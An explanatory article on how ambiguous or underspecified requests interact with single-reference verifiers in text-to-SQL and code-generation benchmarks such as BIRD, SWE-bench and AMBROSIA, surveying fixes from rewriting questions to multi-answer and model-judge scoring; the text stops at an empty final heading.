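# Ambiguous requests and single reference answers in tests of text-to-SQL and code generation

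## How one request can have several correct programs and only one accepted answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in plain language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. For example, someone types "how many orders did we ship in March?", a language model writes the query, and the database runs it and returns the result. Code generation is the broader task of writing a program from a description in words. Researchers compare systems on both tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requests. Each request has a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects the output. The verifier usually relies on a single correct answer. But some requests have two reasonable meanings, each leading to a different valid query, and a system that acts on the meaning the benchmark's creators did not have in mind gets no credit.

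### How a benchmark marks an answer

A text-to-SQL test item consists of a question, a database and a reference answer (also called the gold answer), which is the query the benchmark's creators treat as correct. The system gets the question and at least the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns but doesn't include the data.

BIRD, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, shows where reference answers come from. In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) assembled its 95 databases and 12,751 question-query pairs. One group of annotators wrote the questions, and two SQL annotators then independently wrote a query for each one. If the two queries returned identical results, the item was accepted; if not, experts reviewed them until there was a consensus. The experts picked one query per question as the reference. Writing each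 query twice is meant to catch mistakes, and it probably does. But two competent annotators can also disagree because they interpreted the question differently, and then the benchmark records only the interpretation that was chosen.

To mark a system, the verifier runs its query and the reference query on the same database and compares what comes back. The share of questions on which the two results agree is the execution accuracy. Over N questions, Li and colleagues define it as

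```
EX = (1/N) × Σ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)
```

where Vₙ is the result of the reference query for question n and V̂ₙ is the result of the system's query. The term 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ) equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 if they differ. There is no partial credit.

When BIRD appeared, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on this measure and human SQL writers scored 92.96%. Three years later, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reported 93.0% for a trained model on a subset of BIRD whose reference queries experts had corrected. That subset has about 500 questions, so the model failed about 35. If the meaning of even a few of those 35 were disputed, it would matter when comparing leading systems.

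Code benchmarks use tests instead of a reference query. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. A unit test calls the function on a chosen input and checks the output, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

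SWE-bench applies the same idea to whole software projects. The model receives a problem report from a real project, along with the project's code as it stood when someone filed the report, and has to write a patch. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) explains that the model can't see the tests used to judge the patch. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), some of these tests failed before the patch and must pass after it, and they typically come from the developer's original fix. The rest passed before and must still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official rule, under which a patch that fixes most of the problem counts as a failure, just like one that fixes none of it. So the developer's decisions about how the fix should behave become part of the marking, whether or not the problem report mentioned them.

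### Many programs for one reading

Any nontrivial task has many correct programs, and early scoring methods handled this badly. The simplest, exact match, compares the text of the generated query with that of the reference query. It gives 0 to a query that lists the same conditions in a different order, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues similarly objected that comparing generated code with a reference solution cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same thing.

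Running the queries and comparing their results avoids rejecting a correct query just because it is written differently. In a table that stores people's ages as whole numbers, "age > 34" and "age >= 35" are different strings but always select the same people. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, call two queries semantically equivalent when they return the same result on every possible database. They also measured errors in the scoring of Spider, another standard text-to-SQL benchmark, which at the time compared queries clause by clause. For 21 submitted systems, this method produced false negatives (valid outputs that the verifier rejects) at a rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

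The programs discussed so far are different ways to implement the same reading, or specific meaning, of a request. Comparing execution results works for these programs because their results agree. Programs that implement different readings correctly return different results. Execution accuracy then records a mismatch, just as it would if one of the programs had a bug.

A clear request can also have several correct answers, which is easy to mistake for ambiguity. Zhu and Choi cite the BIRD question "Please list the titles of any two papers that Jundu has written". Any two of the titles will do, but the usual comparison accepts only the pair that the reference query happens to return. They fixed this by making the reference return all the titles and accepting any two of them. This did not require deciding what the user meant, as a question with two readings would.

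### The $150 request

The request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas. Show them in one table" comes from *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous questions. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the request to illustrate a method of looking for second readings. The database has one table of wellness retreats and one of day spas, each with names and prices.

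On one reading the price applies to both kinds of business:

```sql
SELECT Name FROM Day_Spa WHERE Price = 150
UNION
SELECT Name FROM Wellness_Retreat WHERE Price = 150
```

This returns 2 rows, Mountain Retreat and Oasis Day Spa. On the other reading the price belongs to the wellness programs only, and the user wants to see every day spa:

```sql
SELECT Name FROM Day_Spa
UNION
SELECT Name FROM Wellness_Retreat WHERE Price = 150
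```

This returns 6 rows: Mountain Retreat and all five day spas in the table.

AMBROSIA stores both queries as correct, so neither reading is marked wrong. On a benchmark with a single reference answer, the author has to choose one. If the author chooses the first query, which returns 2 rows, a system that returns the second query's 6 rows scores 0, and the reverse happens if the author chooses the second. Neither the wording of the request nor the database settles which query to choose. A reader may well favour one reading, but a score of 0 or 1 can't reflect degrees of preference.

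A benchmark could have a hundred such questions whose author always applied the price to both nouns. A system that did the same could score 100%, while one that applied the price to only one noun could score 0%, even though both wrote flawless SQL.

### When a second reading counts

Almost any sentence has a second reading if one looks hard enough, so researchers in this field count a request as ambiguous only if it has at least two plausible readings that lead to different results. Saparina and Lapata call two queries non-equivalent if their execution results differ in more than layout and format, and they call a question ambiguous for a given database if it corresponds to at least two non-equivalent queries. Yin and colleagues use much the same test and note that two readings do not count if they happen to return the same result on the current data.

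For code, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define ambiguity slightly differently in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, calling a requirement ambiguous when two plausible readings of it give different outputs on at least one input. In one of their examples, a function must remove duplicate occurrences from a list of integers and keep the order of what remains. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program that drops every repeated number returns 1, 3, 5, while a program that keeps one copy of each returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

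Yin and colleagues' version defines "different" by the data stored today, while Yang and colleagues' version defines it by any input that could occur. Today's data are enough for a user who wants one number right now, but not for judging whether a system understood the request, because two readings can give the same result on a small or tidy database.

*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for total revenue. The database holds three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount recorded. SQL's SUM function skips missing values, so the total is $100 whether the query covers all orders or only completed ones. If someone later enters $50 for the pending order, the total for all orders becomes $150, while the total for completed orders stays at $100. If the user meant completed orders but the system added up all of them, the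 verifier would still pass the query on the original data. The user would see the wrong total only when the report ran again after the $50 was entered.

Liang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in AmbiQT, a benchmark in which each question has two valid reference queries. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built it for *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*. Liang and colleagues took the questions where two columns have near-synonymous names, swapped two values in one of those columns, and ran both reference queries before and after the swap. On the original data, the two queries returned the same result in all 1,206 usable pairs. After the swap, they returned different results in 424 pairs and still matched in the other 782.

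Bhaskar and colleagues made these questions by replacing one column of an existing database with two, so agreement on the original data is more or less expected. The 35% therefore measures how often one artificial swap exposes the difference. Liang and colleagues say that finding the frequency in practice would require data on actual corrections.

Models also answer ordinary questions with queries that differ from the reference but return the same result, though some of these queries are plain mistakes rather than second readings. Zhu and Choi trained a model by rewarding it whenever its query returned the reference result, then checked the rewarded queries with a tool that looks for a database on which two queries return different results. On average, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders,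 while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. Sparse data make such accidental matches more likely. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) notes that many quite different queries return an empty table, and all empty tables match.

The standard remedy is to test on more data. Zhong and colleagues altered each reference query in small ways, for instance by changing "age >= 34" to "age > 34", which makes a difference only if the table contains somebody aged exactly 34. On a single database, 5% of the altered queries gave the same results as the originals. Fewer than 1% still did across a thousand randomly generated databases, and Zhong and colleagues kept a small selection of the most useful databases as a test suite. More tests also help with code generation. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT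 Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, scores fell for nearly every model, by up to 23.1% for a single attempt.

Testing on more data reduces the number of wrong queries that pass by luck, but it can also fail a system that chose another defensible reading of the request. Adding a database in which the pending order has an amount makes the query that sums all orders fail, even if another user asking the same question would have wanted that total. A stricter verifier is a better test of agreement with the reference answer, but it is a better test of correctness only when the request has one reading.

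### Where second readings come from

The sources of ambiguity range from grammar to plain omission. Most of the following examples come from benchmarks already mentioned.

- Scope: Saparina and Lapata's "What activities does each gym offer?" can ask for the activities that all gyms have in common, or for a separate list for every gym.
- Attachment: in "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", the contracts may belong to both groups or to the editors alone. The $150 request is of this kind.
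- Vagueness: "What experience do I need for the open position with the greatest salary?" could mean the minimum years, the preferred years or both, if the table has a column for each.
- Overlapping column names: Bhaskar and colleagues imagine someone asking for the capacity of the O2 Arena when the database records standing and seating capacity separately.
- Unstated tie-breaking: "Name the movies with the most ratings" may call for one title or for every title tied at the top.
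- Duplicates: if a wellness retreat and a day spa shared a name, the UNION in the queries above would list it once, while UNION ALL, an equally ordinary choice, would list it twice.
- Unstated output columns: asked for the salary range of two kinds of laboratory staff, a system may return the ranges alone or put the job title next to each.
- Omitted requirements in code: "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits" gives 180 for 3526, or 15 if the author had only odd digits in mind.

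The digits example differs from the others because the request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information needed to determine the result. Yang and colleagues made it by removing detail from a clear HumanEval problem, and hardly anyone would guess "odd digits" from what is left. A careful programmer would multiply all the digits and fail the tests. The tests could also miss the problem if they used only inputs such as 135, which gives 15 either way.

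Researchers disagree about how much of the list counts as ambiguity. Saparina and Lapata exclude unstated output columns and the treatment of missing values because they study ambiguity as a feature of language. Such choices still affected the scores of Yin and colleagues' system, which got no credit for two answers they consider plausible. In one, it added a job title to the salary ranges. In the other, it took a request for venues that "can accommodate 500 people" to mean 500 or more, which is surely what most people would mean, but the reference query required a size of exactly 500.

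Zhu and Choi's corrected reference query for the movie question returns every tied title, and they treat a query that returns only one as a mistake. They have a good case because the question uses a plural noun. If it had asked for "the movie with the most ratings", a query that returned a single title would be easier to defend. Whether a question is judged ambiguous or its reference answer faulty therefore depends partly on who is judging, and so does any count of ambiguous questions.

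### Four views of what to do

One view is that test designers should keep the single reference answer and rewrite the request until it has only one reading. Zhu and Choi had their experts check that every question met this standard. A second view is that test designers should leave the request alone and accept any answer that fits a defensible reading. In *ROSE* (2026), for example, a judging model can pass a query whose result differs from the reference. Bhaskar and colleagues take a third view, that a good system returns the competing readings, each with its own query, and lets the user pick. A fourth view is that the system should ask the user for clarification before it answers. Liang and colleagues add that it should ask only when running the candidate queries has shown that the choice between them can change the result.

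## Keep one reference answer and make the request clear

On this view, an ambiguous question is a defect in the test that the test's maintainers should fix. A programming benchmark is meant to measure programming ability, but when a system fails because it read "remove duplicates" differently from the reference answer, its score doesn't measure whether it can write a program for either reading. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) applies the same reasoning to software tasks and treats underspecified descriptions as unfair to test on.

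A single reference answer also lets two laboratories that mark the same outputs get the same score without relying on a judge's opinion. Marking this way takes little compute, which matters most in training, where a verifier may have to check many attempts at every question.

Unclear requests also favour systems that have memorised the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The tests for one task require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A system that hadn't memorised it could write a sensible fix and still fail. Naming the parameter in the description would remove this advantage, which doesn't reflect coding skill.

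### Skill and the choice of reading

If the view is right, measuring whether a model can write a program and whether it chooses to write that program should give different results. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*. They wrote 20 families of tasks, each with a description that fits two rules. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" allows a program that keeps the order of first appearance (rule A) and a program that sorts the remaining values (rule B). Other families leave open whether a threshold includes the boundary value, or which of the two middle numbers is the median of an even-length list. Each family has six versions with different inputs, which makes 120 instances.

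The models wrote programs from the description alone, from a description that stated one of the rules, and from the description plus three visible tests. The visible tests came in pairs with the same inputs but different expected outputs. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the expected output was 3, 1, 2 under rule A and 1, 2, 3 under rule B. Liang, Gan and colleagues then ran every program on 30 new inputs for which the two rules give different outputs. A program counted as following a rule only if it passed every check for that rule. A model "switched" on an instance if it followed A after seeing A's tests and B after seeing B's.

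The table gives percentages of instances, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Description alone, follows A | Description alone, follows B | B stated in words, follows B | B shown by tests, follows B | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.8 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 21.1 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.0 | 5.8 | 43.3 | 31.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2 | 5.8 | 88.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
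| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4 | 14.7 | 100.0 | 70.3 | 65.8 |

Qwen3.8 wrote a correct program every time the prompt stated the rule, whichever rule it was. From the description alone, it would score 81.4% on a benchmark whose author always meant rule A and 14.7% on one whose author always meant rule B. Neither score measures its programming skill. This is strong, direct evidence for the view, but the researchers designed the descriptions to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often ordinary benchmarks have the problem.

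In the same experiment, adding tests to a request worked much less well than adding a sentence, even though tests are precise and need no prose. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 could implement both rules on every instance, but they switched between rules to match the tests on only about 60% to 66% of instances. Most failures came with rule B's tests. Qwen3.8 followed rule A 95.6% of the time when given A's tests, but followed rule B only 70.3% of the time when given B's. Results also varied by family. Qwen3.8 switched on every version in nine families and on none in three others, and with only 20 families, the 95% interval around its average runs from 47.5% to 83.1%. All five models are fairly small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the three newest, so tests may work better with larger models or with reasoning turned on.

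### Notes attached to BIRD questions

BIRD's creators chose sentences. They attached a note, which they call external knowledge evidence, to questions whose wording doesn't lead directly to the data. Li and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Numeric reasoning notes give a calculation, such as the formula for a percentage.
- Domain notes explain specialist terms. In a medical database, a haematocrit level that "exceeded the normal range" means HCT >= 52.
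- Synonym notes connect an everyday word with a stored value, such as "women" with gender = 'F'.
- Value illustrations explain codes. A basketball player who plays center has pos = C.

The annotators who wrote the reference queries recorded the notes they had relied on. Experts then checked that the question and the note together were enough to produce the query, and corrected any note that was wrong or incomplete. The task becomes Y = f(Q, D, K), where Y is the query, Q the question, D the database and K the note.

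The notes made a large difference to scores when BIRD appeared. The scores given earlier for GPT-4 and human SQL writers were with the notes. Without them, GPT-4 scored 34.88% and the human writers 72.37%, each between 20 and 21 points lower. People who knew SQL well still failed more than a quarter of the questions when they had only the question and the database, so the notes supply information that SQL skill can't replace.

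However, many notes don't resolve any ambiguity in the request. Yun and Lee (2025) point out in *SEED* that a careful system could work out every note except the numeric ones from the database and its description files. The file for the medical database gives the normal range of haematocrit, and another file explains that the Czech code POPLATEK TYDNE stands for weekly issuance. Hardly anyone would call "weekly issuance" ambiguous. A note that gives its code saves the system a search, and finding out how a database stores its values is arguably part of the job.

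A wrong note can also lead a model to write the wrong query for a clear question. One note gives the condition status = 'restricted', but the database stores the word as 'Restricted', so a query that copies this condition misses the matching rows. When Yun and Lee corrected the 105 faulty notes they found in BIRD's development set, the accuracy of CodeS-15B, a model trained for SQL, rose from 44.76% to 54.29% on the affected questions.

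### Rewriting questions and removing tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, went further and edited the questions and reference queries themselves. They recruited ten graduate students with research experience in databases, who spent 15 days on BIRD's development set. The students annotated items individually, reviewed each other's work and then carried out a final inspection. They corrected 412 of the 1,534 items and released the result as BIRD-clear. Wang and colleagues sorted the faults into three categories, each with its own remedy:

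- Incorrect SQL: the question and note express a clear intent, but the query doesn't carry it out. The reviewers corrected the query.
- Ambiguous question: the wording is vague or has several meanings. The reviewers changed the question or the note to agree with the query.
- Unanswerable question: the question refers, for example, to a field that doesn't exist. The reviewers substituted the closest question that the database can answer, and updated the note and query.

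An ambiguous question is therefore reworded to match the existing query. If the reference for the $150 request applied the price to both kinds of business, a reviewer could write "Show wellness programs and day spas that each cost $150". This is a reasonable way to repair a test because no real user needs the other answer.

The largest group of corrections changed only the query, so BIRD-clear fixes wrong answers more than it clarifies ambiguous questions. Some items needed changes to both the query and the question. For example, a query might count every record with COUNT(id) when COUNT(DISTINCT id), which counts each ID once, was more appropriate, and the question might not make clear which count was intended.

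On the 412 items, the score of Wang and colleagues' own system, MCI-SQL, rose from 44.66% to 65.78% after the corrections, a gain of 87 correct answers. The score of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, an openly available model, rose from 41.99% to 43.93%, a gain of 8. On the untouched items, MCI-SQL scored 82.08% and Arctic scored 78.52%. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotation errors had hidden some of both systems' ability. The evidence for Arctic is thin, and because the team that built MCI-SQL also organised the corrections, a second group's corrections would be a useful check on the gap between the two systems.

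Even after this review, some reference queries depend on choices that the questions leave open. One BIRD-clear question asks for the highest bilirubin level on record and the ID, sex and birthday of the patient with that level. The reference query puts the level in the first column and returns one patient. MCI-SQL's query put the level last and could return several patients if they tied. Wang and colleagues list this among the system's errors, but the question doesn't specify a column order or how to handle ties.

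Test designers can avoid choosing a reading by removing unclear tasks. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench. It hired 93 developers who knew Python to examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe, for an underspecified description and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either problem, or if it had another major fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

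GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one with the best software setup that OpenAI tried. To check whether the screening had just kept the easier tasks, OpenAI compared tasks that its developers expected to take about the same time. Scores had risen within these groups too, which suggests that the screening mostly removed tasks that no system could fairly have solved.

Screening is wasteful, since one concerned reviewer out of three was enough to remove a task, and it still misses flawed tasks. In one task that passed, the new tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. But OpenAI's 2026 audit examined only the tasks that one of its models often failed, and still found serious faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark.

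### How much a coding task should disclose

The obvious fix for the get_annotation task is to put the function's name in the description. In SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, human engineers do this by adding an "Interface" section with the names the solution must use. They also add a "Requirements" section that describes its behaviour. But an engineer who writes these sections while looking at the original solution can easily reveal part of it.

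*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* is a study of where that line falls. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) separates two decisions: which program elements a hint should mention, and how much it should reveal about each. For the choice of elements, it proposes a rule called DefUse:

```
DefUse = (names defined in the new code  ∩ names used in the new tests)
       ∪ (names defined in the new tests ∩ names used in the new code)
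```

The tests can fail a working program for not using one of these names, and the system often has no way to guess the name. The hint can leave out the original developer's other new names, because the tests never refer to them.

The proposal is to include only the details on a declaration line: the name, its kind, its file and, for a function, its arguments. One SWE-bench Pro task is to add a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The function chooses a language setting. The short hint gives the function's name, get_best_parsable_locale, its two arguments and the file it belongs in. The full hint is thirteen times as long because it also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

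The researchers tested different selections of names to disclose on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, providing the declaration line for each selected name. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 58.8% of the tasks without hints. It solved 69.5% with DefUse, which disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, and only 72.5% with the broadest selection, which disclosed 17.2. Two open models gained more from moving from DefUse to the broadest selection. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 8.4% without hints, 13.0% with DefUse and 22.1% with the broadest selection. MiniMax M2.5 solved 6.1%, 15.3% and 22.1%, respectively.

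They then kept DefUse as the selection method and varied the detail, using the 68 tasks where DefUse found at least one name. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Content of the hint | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 10.3 | 2.9 | 55.9 |
| Names only | 22.1 | 10.3 | 54.4 |
| Declaration lines | 29.4 | 14.7 | 73.5 |
| Declaration lines and descriptions of behaviour | 27.9 | 23.5 | 57.4 |

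Declaration lines helped all three models, but the effect of the descriptions is much harder to judge. In a separate comparison on the same 68 tasks, DeepSeek solved 72.1% with declaration lines and descriptions, compared with 27.9% in the table. The two comparisons presented the hints in different formats, and the researchers warn against comparing the rates directly. They also ran each setting only once. Such a large gap between hints with much the same content is a reason not to rely on the size of any one difference. On the other benchmarks the effects were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse on FEA-Bench with DefUse hints than with none.

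To find out what gives the solution away, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each piece of information for necessity (how hard it would be to recover without the original solution) and disclosure (how much of the solution it contains). Function signatures averaged 2.45 for necessity and 0 for disclosure. Detailed descriptions of behaviour averaged 1.82 for necessity and 1.81 for disclosure, so they often contain something the system needs but also reveal the solution.

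Missing names are therefore easier to fix than unclear behaviour. In one of the original SWE-bench tasks, the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores an option called copy. OpenAI found that the tests require a warning with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the system can't see, so a list of names wouldn't repair the task. The digits example from the previous section is similar, because only a sentence about odd digits tells the system what to multiply. When it's unclear what the program should do, the designer has to describe the behaviour, even though this does a little of the system's work for it. Human-written requirements don't guarantee a sound task either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

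### The objection from real use

Critics of these repairs say that the repaired request no longer resembles what people write. Yun and Lee argue that text-to-SQL is supposed to help people who don't know the database, but BIRD's notes assume a user who can state that a weekly account has frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE' and who therefore hardly needs the help. Yet when they wrote, 29 of the top 30 systems on BIRD's public ranking used the notes, and the one exception was unpublished. *Retrieval and Augmentation of Domain Knowledge for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2025) likewise finds that the best methods assume question-specific notes will be provided.

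Scores fall sharply without the notes. Yun and Lee ran several systems on BIRD's development set with and without them, and RSL-SQL, which uses GPT-4o, dropped from 65.78% to 54.50%. The ranking of systems can change too. With the notes, DAIL-SQL, which uses GPT-4, scored 56.32% and CodeS-15B scored 55.35%. Without them, DAIL-SQL fell to 35.46% and CodeS-15B to 44.39%. The scores with notes would therefore mislead someone choosing between the two for an office where nobody writes notes.

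Yun and Lee propose having software write the notes. Their system, SEED, picks out the key words in a question, runs small queries to see which columns contain them, and drafts a note from the results. If a question mentions Fremont, for example, SEED can check whether the database has a county, a district or a city of that name. With notes from the GPT-4o version of SEED, DAIL-SQL recovered to 51.63%, and CodeS-15B reached 56.78%, slightly better than with the human notes. Some of the improvement may come from copying BIRD's habits, because SEED also looks at example questions from BIRD's training set. Still, much of the information in the human notes could evidently be found in the database.

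Defenders of the single reference can reply that handling unclear requests is a separate skill and deserves its own test. *BIRD-History* (2026) provides one, with 1,393 underspecified questions built from BIRD. It also gives the system past queries from which it can learn, for instance, how an organisation usually calculates a figure. For software tasks, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* cites Ambig-SWE, which tests whether a system notices missing information and asks for it, and LHAW, which removes details from tasks and measures the effect. Separate tests make a low score easier to diagnose. If a system does well on clear requests and badly on unclear ones, it needs to get better at judging what people mean, and more SQL practice won't help it much.

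I find this reply convincing as test design, but it depends on people reporting both scores. BIRD's ranking shows how easily the score with the notes becomes the one people quote.

### Committing to the most probable reading

Some requests with two readings need no repair, because the context makes one reading much more likely. For example, if every neighbouring function returns an empty list for bad input, a new function should probably do the same, and a test that requires it is fair. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the reviewing agents could open each project's files. This helped them separate true underspecification from ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve.

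The same reasoning supports letting a system commit, which means answering on one reading without asking or offering alternatives. The user gets an answer at once. If the system adds a line such as "I counted completed orders only", the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. OpenAI's argument doesn't go that far, since it is about which tasks are fair to mark, not what a system should tell its user. Under execution accuracy, a system that makes a wrong assumption scores 0 whether or not it states that assumption.

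Committing also requires a system to follow the context when it conflicts with the system's default. In the experiment by Liang, Gan and colleagues, the visible tests provided this context, but 65.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5 wrote after seeing rule B's tests still followed rule A. Past queries may be easier to use. The tool that accompanies *BIRD-History* finds relevant fragments of old queries, such as a calculation or a filter, and supplying them improved all four text-to-SQL systems tested.

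## Accept any answer that fits a defensible reading

Test designers can also change the verifier and keep the request in the words people actually use. The system still returns one query, but either of the two queries for the $150 request would score 1. A query that applied the price only to the day spas would still score 0.

### A question as a distribution over queries

Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, put the case in terms of probability. A system receives an input x, made up of the question and a written version of the schema, and has to produce a query y. Since x usually leaves something open, it doesn't determine y. It only makes some queries more likely than others, which they write as a distribution p(y|x). The task is then to return any query with the highest probability:

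```
ŷ ∈ arg max p(y | x)
```

The expression on the right stands for a set that can have several members, such as two queries that each have a probability of 0.4. If a benchmark stores only one of these queries, Renggli and colleagues call the benchmark incomplete. They distinguish this from an inaccurate reference answer, which isn't among the likely queries and needs correcting.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the schema. In one of their examples, a table of people has a one-character column called "active", and someone asks for the first names of inactive people. The column might hold T and F, Y and N, or T, F and S for "suspended". With the last set, a query for every value except T includes suspended people, while a query for F leaves them out. Even an expert couldn't choose the right codes without seeing the data.

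They found ambiguous questions in Spider too, although its creators had tried to keep them out. "Find boats reserved by Sailor with id 1" could mean the boats' ids, their names or all their details. Another question is about sculptures that are not in gallery 226, and one sculpture in the database has no recorded location. The reference query returns nothing, because SQL's comparison skips missing values. A query that counts an unknown location as "not in gallery 226" returns that sculpture.

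The formula's weakness is that nobody knows p(y|x) for a real question, so someone has to judge which queries are likely. It is also stricter than a rule that accepts any defensible reading. If one reading has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the formula accepts only the first, but many people would call the second defensible.

### Storing several results

The most direct change is to store a result for every valid reading and pass a query that matches any of them. In the notation used earlier for execution accuracy, the score becomes

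```
EX-any = (1/N) × Σ max 1(V, V̂ₙ)
```

where the maximum is over all the results V stored for question n. This keeps the cheap, repeatable marking of a single reference.

Listing every acceptable query is hard because each choice a question leaves open can double the number. A question that leaves open whether to drop duplicates, whether to include missing values and whether to return a name in one column or two has eight acceptable queries, and one with ten such choices has 1,024. Renggli and colleagues warn that writing all the variants and comparing against them could take a great deal of work, and they know of no automatic way to find questions with missing variants. As a partial solution, they asked several language models for their three most likely queries and had a person check the questions where none of these matched the reference. This leaves fewer questions to check, but the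 person still has to work out whether the question is ambiguous or the reference is wrong. Benchmarks such as AMBROSIA avoid the search by building questions around known readings.

Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *NL2SQLBench*, recommend storing several reference answers and give a BIRD question that needs them: "Which school in Contra Costa has the highest number of test takers?" The database can identify a school by its code or by any of three name columns, so four answers with different text can refer to the same school. Hou and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead treat different identifiers of the same thing as equal, which would avoid listing every combination.

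### Looser comparison rules

A designer can also keep one reference and compare results less strictly. A system might answer "Which state has most number of students?" with the state and the number of students, while the reference in Spider returns only the state. For a question about the name and location of the oldest painting, the reference also returns the year, which the question doesn't request. A rule that ignores extra columns would accept sensible answers to both questions. Hou and colleagues suggest partial credit for results with too many or too few columns.

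Every such rule also accepts some wrong answers. Renggli and colleagues counted 24 questions in Spider's test set, about 1%, whose reference query sorts the results without limiting how many it returns. For these, a verifier that ignores row order would accept a query that sorts the results in the wrong order. Ignoring duplicates is easier to defend. Of the simple queries they examined, 151 references remove duplicates, but only a few of the matching questions ask for this. For those few, the rule would accept a query that leaves the duplicates in. The loosest rule they describe pools all the values and ignores which column each came from, so a table in which Ann manages Bob would match one in which Bob manages Ann.

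These rules go wrong because they apply to every question, regardless of its wording. Renggli and colleagues suggest choosing the rules separately for each question. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, an extension of the newer Spider 2.0 benchmark, stores two settings with each question, ignore_order and condition_cols. Their names suggest that they control whether row order matters and which columns the verifier compares. For one question about a forest survey, condition_cols lists seven columns and skips the fourth.

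The main benchmark, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, has 632 problems based on company databases. In October 2025, XLANG Lab fixed a fault in its evaluation software and updated the affected scores, but it didn't say in the announcement how the software treats extra columns or row order. Renggli and colleagues complain that people often have to infer such rules from a benchmark's code, and without them a reader can't tell what a pass means. XLANG Lab also revised a file of questions in July 2025 to resolve ambiguities.

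For code, the equivalent is to loosen hidden tests that demand something the description never mentions, such as Django's edit_only parameter.

### The Prover and the Refuter

No fixed rule about columns can establish that "top seller" may mean the most units or the most revenue. A language model can judge this from the question. Two earlier model judges, LLM-SQL-Solver and FLEX, decide mainly by comparing the system's query with the reference. *ROSE* introduces a judge of the same name that first considers the query without the reference. It works in stages:

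1. The verifier runs the system's query. A query that doesn't run scores 0.
2. If the result differs from the reference result, a model called the Prover reads the question, any note attached to it, the database description, the query and its result. It doesn't see the reference query. It decides whether the query answers the question and gives a reason. If it rejects the query, the score is 0.
3. If the Prover accepts the query, a second model call, the Refuter, gets the same material along with the reference query, its result and the Prover's reason. It looks for a serious error that the Prover missed. If it finds one, the score is 0.
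4. If the two results matched at the start, the Prover has no role. The Refuter compares the two queries, without their results, to catch a query that matched by accident.

A query that passes these checks scores 1. The Refuter also outputs a judgment on whether the question is ambiguous and whether the reference is wrong.

A mismatch with the reference is therefore evidence against a query, but it isn't enough to fail it. The Refuter is warned that the reference may contain errors and told to overturn the Prover only on strong grounds. The Prover is told to be lenient about wording and strict about explicit conditions. For "Which product is the top seller this quarter?", a query can rank products by units or by revenue and pass. It fails if it ignores the quarter or returns the top ten products.

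### Agreement with experts

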